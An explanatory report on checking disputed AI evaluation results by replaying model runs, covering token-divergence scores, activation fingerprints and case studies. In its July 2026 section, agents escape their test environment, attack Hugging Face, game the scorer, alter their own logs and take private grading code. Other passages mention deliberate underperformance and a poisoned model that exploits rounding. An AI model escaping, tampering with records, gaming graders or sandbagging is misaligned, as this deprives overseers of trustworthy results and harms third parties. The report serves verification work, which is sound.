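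The test is too weak to settle the 41% dispute. Suppose noise changes 25 grades in 1,000, about half in each direction, and the inspectorate turned ten failures into passes. The replay might then show 23 recorded passes that now fail and 12 recorded failures that now pass. With 35 changed grades, an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the verifier needs to look at the tokens as well as the grades.

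### Scoring each recorded token

Two freely generated texts are hard to compare after their first difference. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem with Token-DiFR ("token divergence from reference"). The verifier runs the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model in one prefill pass, so an early difference cannot affect the comparison of later tokens.

The verifier also uses the recorded seed to regenerate the noise that the sampler added to each logit. If token i has the logit ℓᵢ and the noise gᵢ, and the temperature is T, its total is

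zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

This is the Gumbel-max rule multiplied by T, which does not change the winner. If v is the token with the highest total and r is the recorded token, the score is

δ = z_v − z_r

The score is zero if the verifier chooses the recorded token. Otherwise, it measures how much the logits would have to change for the verifier to choose it.

In the earlier example of three tokens at temperature 1, the totals were 2.3, 2.4 and −0.2, so the verifier chooses the second token. If the record contains the second token, the score is 0. If it contains the first, the score is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, which a rounding error could explain. If it contains the third, the score is 2.4 − (−0.2) = 2.6, which would require a much larger error.

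A single token is rarely enough to tell manipulation from noise, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens, after capping the largest so that a few outliers don't dominate. It then compares the average with a threshold taken from runs known to be honest. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more manipulation. Karvonen and colleagues mostly report results with false alarms limited to 1%. That may be acceptable for one decision about a whole test, but if the verifier judged 1,000 honest answers separately, it would wrongly flag about ten, as many as the margin in the 41% dispute.

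### What the scores can detect

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. In each configuration, the model answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, or about a million tokens at most. The verifier always used vLLM on a single H200.

One configuration was the same as the verifier's. Four had no deliberate fault but used different hardware or software: four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's library in place of vLLM. The other four each had one deliberate fault: weights quantized to 4 bits, a KV cache stored in an 8-bit format, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

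At least 98% of tokens matched in most of the honest configurations. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, show why that figure is not enough to separate honest runs from faulty ones. In this table, one token in 100 scored above the value in the third column, and one in 1,000 scored above the value in the fourth:

| Configuration of the recorded run | Tokens that matched | 99th percentile of δ | 99.9th percentile of δ |
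|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 100% (rounded) | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Honest, Hugging Face's library | 95% | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 96% | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 1.35 | 3.07 |
| Wrong seed | 85% | 4.27 | 6.70 |

Even with the wrong seed, 85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is so much more likely than the others that the sampling noise doesn't change which one is chosen. With the wrong temperature, more tokens matched than in the honest run on an A100. The honest run with Hugging Face's library had higher scores than the run with 4-bit weights.

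Large faults are still easy to detect with enough tokens. For this model, a random 300-token batch from the 4-bit run scored higher than a random honest batch 99.9% of the time. Under the 1% limit on false alarms, near-perfect detection took about 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights, up to 10,000 for the 8-bit cache, and only a few hundred for the wrong seed. A full evaluation produces far more tokens than this, so an inspectorate could not secretly run a heavily quantized version of the model and expect to pass the check. One long answer may be enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but a subtler fault shows up only in the average over many answers, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong with the run but not which answers are affected.

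Small faults are harder to detect when honest runs can come from several kinds of GPU, because the verifier has to set its threshold above the noisiest honest configuration. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably detect the temperature of 1.1 under these conditions, even with 10,000 tokens. They also missed a simulated bug in which the sampler chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults they tried. For the two smaller models, which are dense, allowing different GPUs made detection only slightly harder.

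The researchers left runs that used Hugging Face's library out of the main comparison for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Including them would have meant accepting differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache. They say the user must decide whether such differences are acceptable, since no statistical test can define what counts as an honest run. In a dispute, the two sides would need to list the acceptable hardware and software before the test, because each would otherwise have an interest in widening or narrowing the list afterwards.

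If nobody recorded the seed, the verifier can measure how improbable the recorded tokens are under the trusted model (their cross-entropy). For faults such as quantization, this takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens as a check that uses the seed. A quantized model's tokens are slightly more improbable on average, so someone hiding the quantization can easily evade the cross-entropy check by lowering the temperature until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized models in tests with this adjustment.

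### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Tokens carry limited information about the arithmetic behind them. A prover can provide more by recording activations, the values the model computes between its layers. Storing all of them would take too much space, so researchers have developed compact fingerprints of them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and keeps the 128 largest values with their positions. It keeps large values because rounding affects them least. Many of the small ones are left over when two nearly equal numbers cancel, so a tiny error can change them completely. The method encodes the values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing every last-layer activation for those tokens would take 262,000 bytes for Llama-3.1-8B.

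The verifier computes the same activations in a prefill pass and compares the two sets. In bf16, it accepts the fingerprint if the exponents differ for at most 38 of the 128 values and the mantissas of the remaining values differ by a mean of at most 10 steps and a median of at most 8. Ong and colleagues chose these thresholds after measuring the errors between different GPUs, numbers of GPUs and attention kernels. In their tests, the method accepted every honest run and rejected every run with a different model, prompt or precision.

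Karvonen and colleagues report that a single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect smaller changes such as quantization. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a shared random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a handful, then measures the distance between the prover's result and the verifier's. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

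Both kinds of fingerprint show only that someone ran the right model on the recorded text, not that the model generated it. If the inspectorate writes a correct answer itself and feeds it through the real model, the model will compute genuine activations for that text, and the verifier will reproduce them. The fingerprints will be valid even if the model would never have generated that answer.

Systems that rely on fingerprints therefore need a separate check on sampling. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on text generated by computers its developers did not control. The developers used TOPLOC to check the computation and added other checks for the sampling and the data. For a disputed evaluation, Token-DiFR matters more than fingerprints because it tests whether the model and seed would have produced those tokens. Fingerprints could then help identify a subtle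 change in the weights or number format.

### How much freedom does an honest run leave?

Rinberg and colleagues ask how many different tokens an honest run could have produced with the same seed. They treat the model's probabilities p as slightly random, because rounding varies from run to run, and define the fixed-seed posterior as

P(t | seed) = the probability, over honest variations in p, that Sample(p, seed) = t

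A perfectly deterministic engine would give one token a probability of 1 and every other token 0 at every position, whereas an ordinary server has two or three plausible tokens at a few positions.

The inverse probability transform makes this easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the first token's segment runs from 0 to 0.490 and the second's from 0.490 to 0.934. If the random number u is 0.6, no realistic rounding error will move a boundary past it, so the second token is practically certain. If u is 0.489, the result depends on rounding. If the boundary at 0.490 varies with a standard deviation of 0.005, an honest run will produce the first token about 58% of the time and the second about 42%.

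The verifier can reject any token whose probability falls below a threshold set using honest runs. Rinberg and colleagues developed the measure to limit how much secret information someone could hide in a model's output. The same calculation shows how much choice a dishonest prover would have in an evaluation.

In the researchers' experiments, about 2% of tokens were "branching points", where rounding could change the choice. A 1,000-token answer would have about 20 such points. With two options at each, which is an approximation, that gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible texts. This is a tiny fraction of everything a model could write, but an exact replay would accept only one of them. The researchers warn that the estimate is simplified and that an adversary may be able to find prompts with more branching points.

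A prover can manipulate the result without editing anything, by rerunning the same seed under different server loads and keeping the answers it prefers. Token scores would not reveal this, because they would all be as low as in an honest run.

The load experiment by Xin and colleagues suggests how much a prover could gain. About 25 in every 1,000 of Qwen's answers changed across the three levels of load. If every change also changed the grade, a typical run would pass about half of those 25 items. Choosing the best of the three results for each item would therefore add around 12 passes, more than the ten-item margin in the 41% dispute. Some changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another, which would reduce the gain, but a prover could also make more than three runs. The gain would be larger on a test like AIME, where noise affects reasoning models much more.

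### When only a few tokens are altered

A prover may need to edit very little text to inflate a score. On a multiple-choice test, changing the final letter of ten answers could raise a score from 400 to 410. Less conspicuously, the prover might insert one wrong or helpful token early in the model's reasoning, then let the model continue normally with the same seed. The model would have generated all the later tokens itself, given the altered beginning.

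Averaging over the whole test would miss this. Suppose the 1,000 answers contain a million tokens, and ten altered tokens each have a score of 10. They raise the average by 10 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.0001. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the answers on an A100 and checking them on an H200 raised the average to about 0.02, which is 200 times as much. Capping the scores further reduces the effect of the altered tokens.

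Checking only some of the positions in an answer, like replaying only some of the answers, can miss a small manipulation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing private models, points out that the chance of detection depends on how many places an attack has to alter. Checking a tenth of the positions would miss a single altered token nine times out of ten, so a verifier that replays an answer should score all of its tokens.

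The highest score in each answer is a better statistic for detecting final-letter edits. Karvonen and colleagues did not test such edits, but they found that focusing on the highest scores helped detect rare faults. When they ignored scores below the 99.99th percentile, they could detect the simulated two-token bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B with 10,000 tokens, after the ordinary average had failed.

The highest score detects manipulation better when the verifier's hardware closely matches the original. With the same configuration, about one honest token in 100,000 scored above 2.4, so a threshold of 2.4 would flag about ten honest tokens in a million-token test. If the original run used one A100 and the verifier used an H200, the threshold would have to rise to 9.1 to keep the same number of false alarms. An altered letter with a score of 6 would then go undetected, although it would be flagged if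 the configurations matched.

Those figures leave out tokens that the verifier's sampler would not have allowed. The tests used two common filters, which discard every token outside the 50 most likely (top-k) or outside the group that makes up 95% of the probability (top-p). Rounding can move a token across one of these cutoffs, which makes its score infinite. This happened to about 1 token in 10,000 when Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on the verifier's own configuration, and to about 11 in 10,000 on four H200s. At the higher rate, most honest 1,000-token answers would contain at least one infinite score.

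Rinberg and colleagues report a similar problem with their measure, which rated about 0.1% of honest Qwen tokens as maximally suspicious. To address this, they also check the token's rank by logit before any filtering. They class a token with a low probability under the seed as merely "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, and as "dangerous" otherwise. This would reduce the alarms, but an altered answer letter might also be classed as merely "suspicious", because all the offered letters are likely to rank fairly high. An inspectorate could instead turn off both filters for the test, although the model would then occasionally pick very unlikely tokens.

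The verifier can also check the answer letters separately. In a multiple-choice test there are only 1,000 of them, so it can use a much lower threshold without many false alarms. If the answer letters behaved like other tokens, a threshold of 0.01 would flag about one honest letter on matching hardware, and a threshold of 0.72 would do the same if the original run used four H200s. Checking only the letters would miss an edit earlier in the reasoning, so the verifier would still need the highest score for the whole answer.

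The grades of the flagged answers provide further evidence. False alarms should affect passes and failures about equally, apart from differences in length. Suppose 41% of the answers on a test pass and the verifier flags ten answers. If all ten flags were false alarms, the probability that every flagged answer is a pass would be 0.41¹⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. If only four of the ten are passes, noise is a plausible explanation. This comparison can support an accusation that someone inflated the score, but it doesn't show which flagged answers are false.

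Replacing a whole answer is much riskier for the prover than editing a letter. If the text came from another model, or from the same model with another seed, high scores would appear throughout the answer. The wrong-seed results suggest that a few hundred tokens would be enough to expose the replacement. A prover who knows about the check would therefore prefer to make small edits or choose among honest runs.

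A careful prover could also keep each edit below the threshold. If the model was almost undecided between B and C, changing the letter might produce a score of only 0.1. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a related attack on systems that combine several AI steps. The verifier ran a step several times and accepted the recorded result if it was close enough to the new ones. When an attacker aimed for the known threshold, the verifier caught 3 of 15 fabricated results, and 2 of 15 when it used more runs. More runs give a more precise estimate of the distance, but this only makes the verifier more confident in accepting a fabrication that is already within the permitted distance.

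Fifteen attempts by one type of attacker can't establish a general success rate, but the reasoning applies to token scores too. Collecting more tokens helps the verifier detect a fault that affects all of them, but not an edit small enough to fall within the agreed tolerance.

### Where exact matching still has the advantage

When the replay must match exactly, the prover can't hide an edit within a permitted margin of error. If the engine always gives the same result, changing an answer from B to C causes a mismatch even when the model found the two almost equally likely, and the prover can't get a different answer by rerunning the test under a different load.

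The false-alarm rate can also be very low. For *EigenAI*, engineers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, 10,000 runs in total, and all the hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched. Xin and colleagues tested Detent on a Llama model under changing loads and found no changed tokens in 45,184 comparisons. On systems this consistent, a single mismatched token is a reason to investigate, whereas on an ordinary server it would mean very little.

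This advantage disappears if the verifier uses hardware that rounds differently. *EigenAI* reports differences of about 10⁻⁷ between the logits of an A100 and an H100. These are far too small to matter in most answers, but they change the hash completely. A hash shows only whether two sets of values are equal, so the parties should also keep the tokens and, if possible, the logits. The verifier can then measure the difference when the hashes differ.

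Someone who controls the weights may be able to exploit differences in rounding. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a way to check model outputs within a certified tolerance, notes that a poisoned model can turn harmless rounding differences into different outputs. Such a model might give one answer on the owner's servers and another on the inspectorate's, with both runs inside the tolerance. *FlashProve-Next* does not claim to detect this. Exact matching on one agreed configuration would at least prevent either side from choosing between the two outputs after seeing the score.

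Tolerance-based scores are still useful after an exact replay fails, because the pattern of scores can suggest a cause. Small differences across many answers would suggest a different GPU, kernel or number format. High scores throughout all answers would suggest a different model, seed or prompt. One high score in an otherwise matching answer would be more consistent with an edit, although a hardware fault could look similar. The verifier could then rerun that item on the original type of machine to see whether the same token appears again.

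None of these patterns shows whether a mismatch was deliberate. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public, three had noticeably higher scores than expected from the reference model. Two of those three used an older version of the chat template, which probably explained much of the difference. An inspectorate that used the wrong template by mistake would produce the same scores as one that used it to change the result, so the parties need to agree in advance on what happens when a replay uncovers an error that could be innocent.

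## Which manipulations would an exact match rule out?

An exact match shows that one particular set of weights, inputs, settings and seeds produces the recorded answers. In symbols, the verifier has confirmed that

F(W, x, c, s) = y

where F is the engine's computation, W is the configuration (weights, number formats, software and hardware), x is the text the model reads, c is the sampler's settings, s is the seed and y is the recorded output. If the agreed grader then finds 410 passes in y, the score follows as well. Karvonen and colleagues call the things that determine the output, such as the weights, precision, sampling settings and seed, the specification. A match shows that the output fits the specification, but not that the specification was a fair one.

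The equation would hold even if the prover had never run the model this way. The conclusion that it did rests on how unlikely another process would be to produce the same text, which is extremely unlikely for long outputs. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B described earlier, a copy with 4-bit weights chose the same token as the original 93% of the time. If tokens matched independently, it would reproduce a 100-token answer about once in 1,400 tries. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 left 99% of tokens unchanged, but under the same assumption, the chance of ten 100-token answers all matching is about 1 in 23,000.

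An exact match is weaker evidence when the outputs are short. Suppose a 1,000-item multiple-choice test records only the chosen letter, and a quantized copy of the model has an independent 98% chance of picking the same letter as the original on each item. The copy would match the original on every item in a random sample of 20 about two thirds of the time. The chance of it matching on all 1,000 items is about two in a billion.

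Matching text also can't rule out a change to the weights that didn't affect these answers. If someone had trained the model to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input, and the test didn't include that phrase, every token could still match. Comparing hashes of the weight files would reveal the change.

To get from a match to "nobody manipulated the result", the two sides would also have to accept that:

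1. the recorded prompts, settings and grading code are the ones they agreed on
2. the weights belong to the model in dispute, and the owner will release that same model
3. the software runs the model correctly and the grader marks its answers correctly
4. the items, prompts and tools are a fair test of the capability
5. nobody trained the model on the items, and the model did not hold back
6. the prover did not choose the reported run from several.

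Hashes and agreed files can establish the first two. The others need evidence from outside the run:

| Manipulation | Result of an exact replay | Complementary check |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the model's answers | Mismatch | Rerunning the tools, in case someone edited a tool's result instead |
| Substituting another model or a quantized copy | Mismatch, if the verifier has the right weights | Hash of the weights |
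| Using undeclared prompts or settings | Mismatch, if the verifier uses the agreed ones | Commitment before the run |
| Altering the grading | Answers match, score differs | Agreed grading code |
| Picking favourable test items | Match | Random draw from an agreed pool |
| Training on the test | Match | New items, unseen until the weights are fixed |
| Using weak prompts or tools | Match | A second team that tries to raise the score |
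| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Match | Further training on similar tasks, to see whether the score jumps |
| A fault in the evaluation software | Match | A second, independently written implementation |
| Releasing different weights from the tested ones | Match | Hash of the deployed weights |
| Hiding earlier runs or choosing a convenient seed | Match | Advance registration of runs, and a joint seed |

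### What a replay exposes

A replay exposes differences between what a party declared and what it did. To pass off an edited answer as the model's own, the inspectorate would need an input that makes the real model produce the edited text. If both sides have fixed the prompts and settings and generated the seed jointly, the inspectorate has no inputs left to vary.

Whether an exact match rules out substitution depends on where the verifier gets its copy of the weights. Suppose the owner runs the test on its own servers and wants a low score. It could run a weaker model and give the inspectorate the same model for the replay, and every token would match. The verifier needs a hash that ties the weights to the model in question, such as one the owner published before anyone planned the test.

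An exact match also doesn't rule out undeclared prompts if the verifier copies the prompts from the prover's record, because the replay will then include any slanted instruction. The verifier should start from the agreed test and compare the exact tokens that the model received, since the chat template can add text that isn't in any question file.

Altered grading needs only the offline regrading described earlier, without the model.

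### What passes unnoticed

An exact match would not rule out biased item selection, because every answer in a biased test can be genuine. Suppose half the items in the pool are old and half are new, and the model solves 45% of the old items and 33% of the new. A test with an even mix has an expected score of 39%. If the inspectorate draws 67% of its items from the old half, the expected score rises to 41%, and a replay still reproduces the result exactly.

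Training on the test usually means giving a model the questions in advance so that it scores higher. In the 41% dispute, the owner would instead benefit from training the model to fail those items. In both cases the training has changed the weights before the run starts, so the replay repeats its effect. The remedy is to use items the owner has not seen. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from an existing safety suite. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that encryption kept the prompts and the weights confidential during the run.

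Weak prompting can change a score far more than the single point in the 41% dispute. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how two OpenAI researchers changed two settings in the software around GPT-5.6 Sol for ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its context. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it. With a run record, a replay could match either score exactly. An owner who wanted to stay below a 20% threshold would prefer the official settings and could truthfully say it had used the standard test.

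A model may also underperform without being told to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model underperforms because something in the prompt suggests a test, the same prompt and seed will produce the same underperformance in the replay. Deterministic execution helps a little, because a tester can change one sentence of the prompt and know that server load did not cause any change in the output. But even a trivial rewording can change a long answer, so the tester still needs many test items to tell concealment from chance.

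A deterministic engine can still be wrong, as Qin and colleagues note, and it will repeat its errors exactly. Verma cites an experiment that ran the same weights, prompts and settings on the same hardware with five different inference engines. One reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points. Some of the variation came from default settings that a user could correct, and the rest came from the numerical effects of speed optimisations. If each engine were deterministic, five verifiers using different engines could each replay their own run exactly and still report accuracies up to 16.6 points apart.

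The replay can't reveal the last two gaps, different deployed weights and unreported runs, because it covers only one run of one set of weights. At least one well-known dispute has centred on these gaps.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he described as the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores, and some accused him of fraud. The Decoder (2024) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis got lower scores from the public files than from a version the developers hosted, and that the developers said they had uploaded the wrong weights.

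Nearly a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a new set of weights, the data and the evaluation code. He had found a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). The corrected score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 70.8% instead of 79.7%. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test with 1,319 problems, it was 95.2% instead of 99.2%. The GSM8K scores differ by 4 points, or about 52 problems. By Miller's formula, the standard error of the difference between two such runs is about 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

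A replay in September would have shown whether the published weights produced the recorded answers, which was the main question. It would also have tested the accusation, which Chaudhary denied, that the hosted version was passing requests to Anthropic's Claude. If the answers had come from Claude, the replay would have stopped matching them within a few words. A replay would have missed the grading bug if the verifier had reused the same grading code. Finding that bug required someone to read the code or grade the answers another way.

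By October, a replay could prove much less. One sceptic pointed out that the developers had had a month to train a new model that fitted their account. Without a September hash of the weights, an exact match would show only that the October weights produced the October scores.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same prompt. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced by Willison, cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The downloadable model was a different version.

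In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name on the ranking included the word "Experimental". But Meta did not disclose that the result did not apply to the public model. LMArena added the public model to the ranking and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these comparisons the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

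A replay with the experimental weights would have matched, but it wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because nobody doubted that the ranked model had written those answers. The useful comparison for a buyer or regulator is with the downloadable weights, since those belong to the model that people will use, and it would have produced a mismatch almost immediately. The votes can't be replayed, though LMArena can show that it counted them correctly.

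Even this comparison would not have shown how Meta chose its entry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and found that a few companies could try many variants and withdraw scores they did not like. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would average about two standard deviations above the mean. The variants presumably did differ in quality, so some of the best one's lead would be real, but replaying it could not show how much was luck.

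### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K2 hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies run them for customers. In 2025 the lab released a test to compare these hosts because their performance was inconsistent and customers had no easy way to check it, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test looks at tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to outside programs. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some hosts were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference on coarse measures of tool use. A customer might well have suspected these hosts of running a cheaper, quantized model.

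vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much of such a gap can come from elsewhere. Its author ran the published weights in vLLM on about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls, and vLLM made 218. The author traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, so the model often carried on the conversation as plain text.
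- When an earlier message was empty, the chat template inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser rejected some tool calls because their identifiers did not have the expected form.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to roughly 1,000. Some of the remaining gap came from the model calling tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with software that restricts what the model can write, so the reference also depended on more than the model itself.

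A host that replayed its own faulty run would have got a perfect match. An exact comparison between a host and Moonshot would probably have failed everywhere because their software and hardware differed. Still, the records needed for a replay would have made each fault quick to find. For the first two, the model's input tokens differed from those in Moonshot's service, which a reader can see without running anything. For the third, the model's text contained a tool call that the software then discarded. If the input tokens had matched and the output had not, the next things to check would have been the weights, number formats and sampler settings.

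Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd scores reported for a later model, K2 Thinking, to users choosing the wrong sampler settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode on its own service and has published a broader set of tests for hosts. The tests take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. They can't prove that a host runs the right weights, but they work on hosts whose arithmetic differs from Moonshot's.

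### Anthropic's serving bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and some suspected the company of reducing quality at busy times to save money. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand and blamed three bugs, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first sent requests to servers set up for a different context length and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some output. The third, a compiler fault in the step that selects the most likely tokens, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

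This case suits replay best because the fault was in the computation itself. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a company explanation quoted in Willison (2025). A token-by-token comparison shows where the sampler dropped the most likely token, even if the final answer is still correct.

The result would depend on where Anthropic ran the replay. On a server with a correct compiler, the affected answers would not match. On the same faulty server, they might or might not match. Learn Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of the company's account, describes a compiler fault that came and went with unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. A mismatch on another type of chip would not by itself show a fault, because Anthropic serves Claude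 on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which would not be expected to agree bit for bit even when they all work properly.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. A company could avoid this problem by regularly replaying its own prompts. A replay could show that a server had computed something wrong, but it couldn't confirm or rule out the users' suspicion that this was intentional.

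An exact match would not rule out changes to the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced new complaints to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API and the inference layer were unaffected. Replaying the model's calls would therefore have produced exact matches even while users were getting worse results.

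### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The suspected party in the disputes above was a company, but in July 2026 it was the models under test. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings of two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept those answers as legitimate, including by altering the logs of their own actions. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

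A replay could have exposed the altered logs if a separate system had kept the inputs, tool results and seeds out of the agents' reach. The model would have regenerated its original text, which would have differed from the doctored version. A replay could also have exposed the changed settings, but only if the verifier used the settings that OpenAI had chosen before the test. If the verifier had copied the settings from the affected machines, the results could have matched.

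A replay could not have shown that the answers were illegitimate, because an agent that used a shortcut would use it again and produce the same output. Investigators learned about the agents' motives from the recorded reasoning. A full live replay was not an option either, since about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages while acting on systems that have since changed, and it would have meant repeating the attack. The verifier would instead have had to run the models in isolation and feed them the recorded tool results. An outsider could not do even that because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents.

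METR's demands for investigating such incidents go well beyond a replay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run the models in similar situations, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff and searches of the training data.

### Does replay check the part that nobody disputes?

In these cases, people argued about which model had run, whether the template and grader worked, how many variants a company had tried, and what somebody had intended. Apart from Anthropic's bugs, hardly anyone disputed that the recorded inputs would produce the recorded outputs. This supports the objection that replay makes only that step nearly certain, at considerable expense, while two settings in the software around a model can move its score by 25 points.

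A match still narrows the dispute to particular choices. Before a replay, the owner in the 41% dispute can claim that the inspectorate skewed the result without saying how. After a match on the agreed weights, test and joint seed, and a correct regrading, the owner has to name the choice it objects to, such as the test items, the template, the set of tools or the engine, which gives the inspectorate a specific claim to answer.

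Some of those claims can be settled without running the model again. If the owner objects to the rule for finding the final answer, both sides can apply another rule to the same 1,000 answers and count the difference exactly. Other claims require new runs. A new template, for example, changes what the model reads and so can change every answer, even with the same seed, and the new run has its own noise. If that noise is at its upper bound, measuring a one-point effect with a standard error of half a point would take about 20 runs with each template.

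Past disputes may also make replay look less useful than it is. None of these five began with a complete run record that outsiders could test, and for Reflection 70B and the Kimi hosts, much of the confusion came from not knowing what had run. A record alone would have helped, but a careless or dishonest party can write a false one, and replay tests whether it is true. People might also be more tempted to forge answers under an agreement that restricts a model at 40% than in a contest for publicity. A rule that makes forgery easy to catch would deter most of it, so counting the forgeries that still occurred would understate the rule's value.

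An exact match would rule out edited answers, but a party could still easily choose a weak prompt, and the replay would match in every bit. On balance, requiring replay helps only if the agreement also covers the choice of items, prompts and tools. If one side made those choices alone, the requirement would mostly change its method of cheating.

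## How could parties that distrust each other carry out the replay?

A replay brings the weights, the test items and the run record together on one machine. In the 41% dispute, the owner wants to keep its weights secret, the inspectorate wants to keep its test items secret, and neither would accept a result from a computer that the other controls. Commercial systems already solve part of this problem, and proposals for agreements between states use many of the same components.

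### Receipts, deposits and a committee

*EigenAI* describes a service that makes a model's operator financially liable for the model's answers. The client signs a request that fixes the software container (a packaged copy of the programs needed), the GPU type, the driver version, the sampling rules and the seed. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output. The operator then encrypts the request and output and publishes them with the receipt, so it can't change them later.

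For a set period, anyone may challenge the result. In a light audit, a few verifiers rerun the request, and the operator faces no penalty if they disagree. In a full challenge, each member of a committee reruns the request on the same type of GPU inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is meant to hide the data even from whoever runs the machine. Several servers each hold a share of the decryption key and release their shares only to enclaves running the approved software. Each member then votes on whether its output matches the operator's byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote yes, the operator loses a deposit of cryptocurrency, and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

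Suppose cheating would earn the operator G, the deposit is S and the chance of a challenge is c. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − c)G − cS

which is negative when c is greater than G/(G + S). If the deposit is nine times the possible gain, challenging one result in ten is enough to remove the profit.

According to *EigenAI*, a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but convicting the operator depends on a committee vote. Under the two-thirds rule, slightly more than a third of the committee could also convict an honest operator. The design therefore assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the money at stake.

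Neither the deposit nor the committee suits rival states very well. Releasing a model early could be worth more to a state than any deposit it would agree to. A state also might not accept a vote among strangers who all depend on the same manufacturers' enclaves. The signed receipt and the split key would still be useful.

### Replaying parts of a training run

An owner could also influence a test beforehand by training the model to fail it. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to check whether a company that fine-tunes a model for a client followed the agreed procedure. The check applies to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

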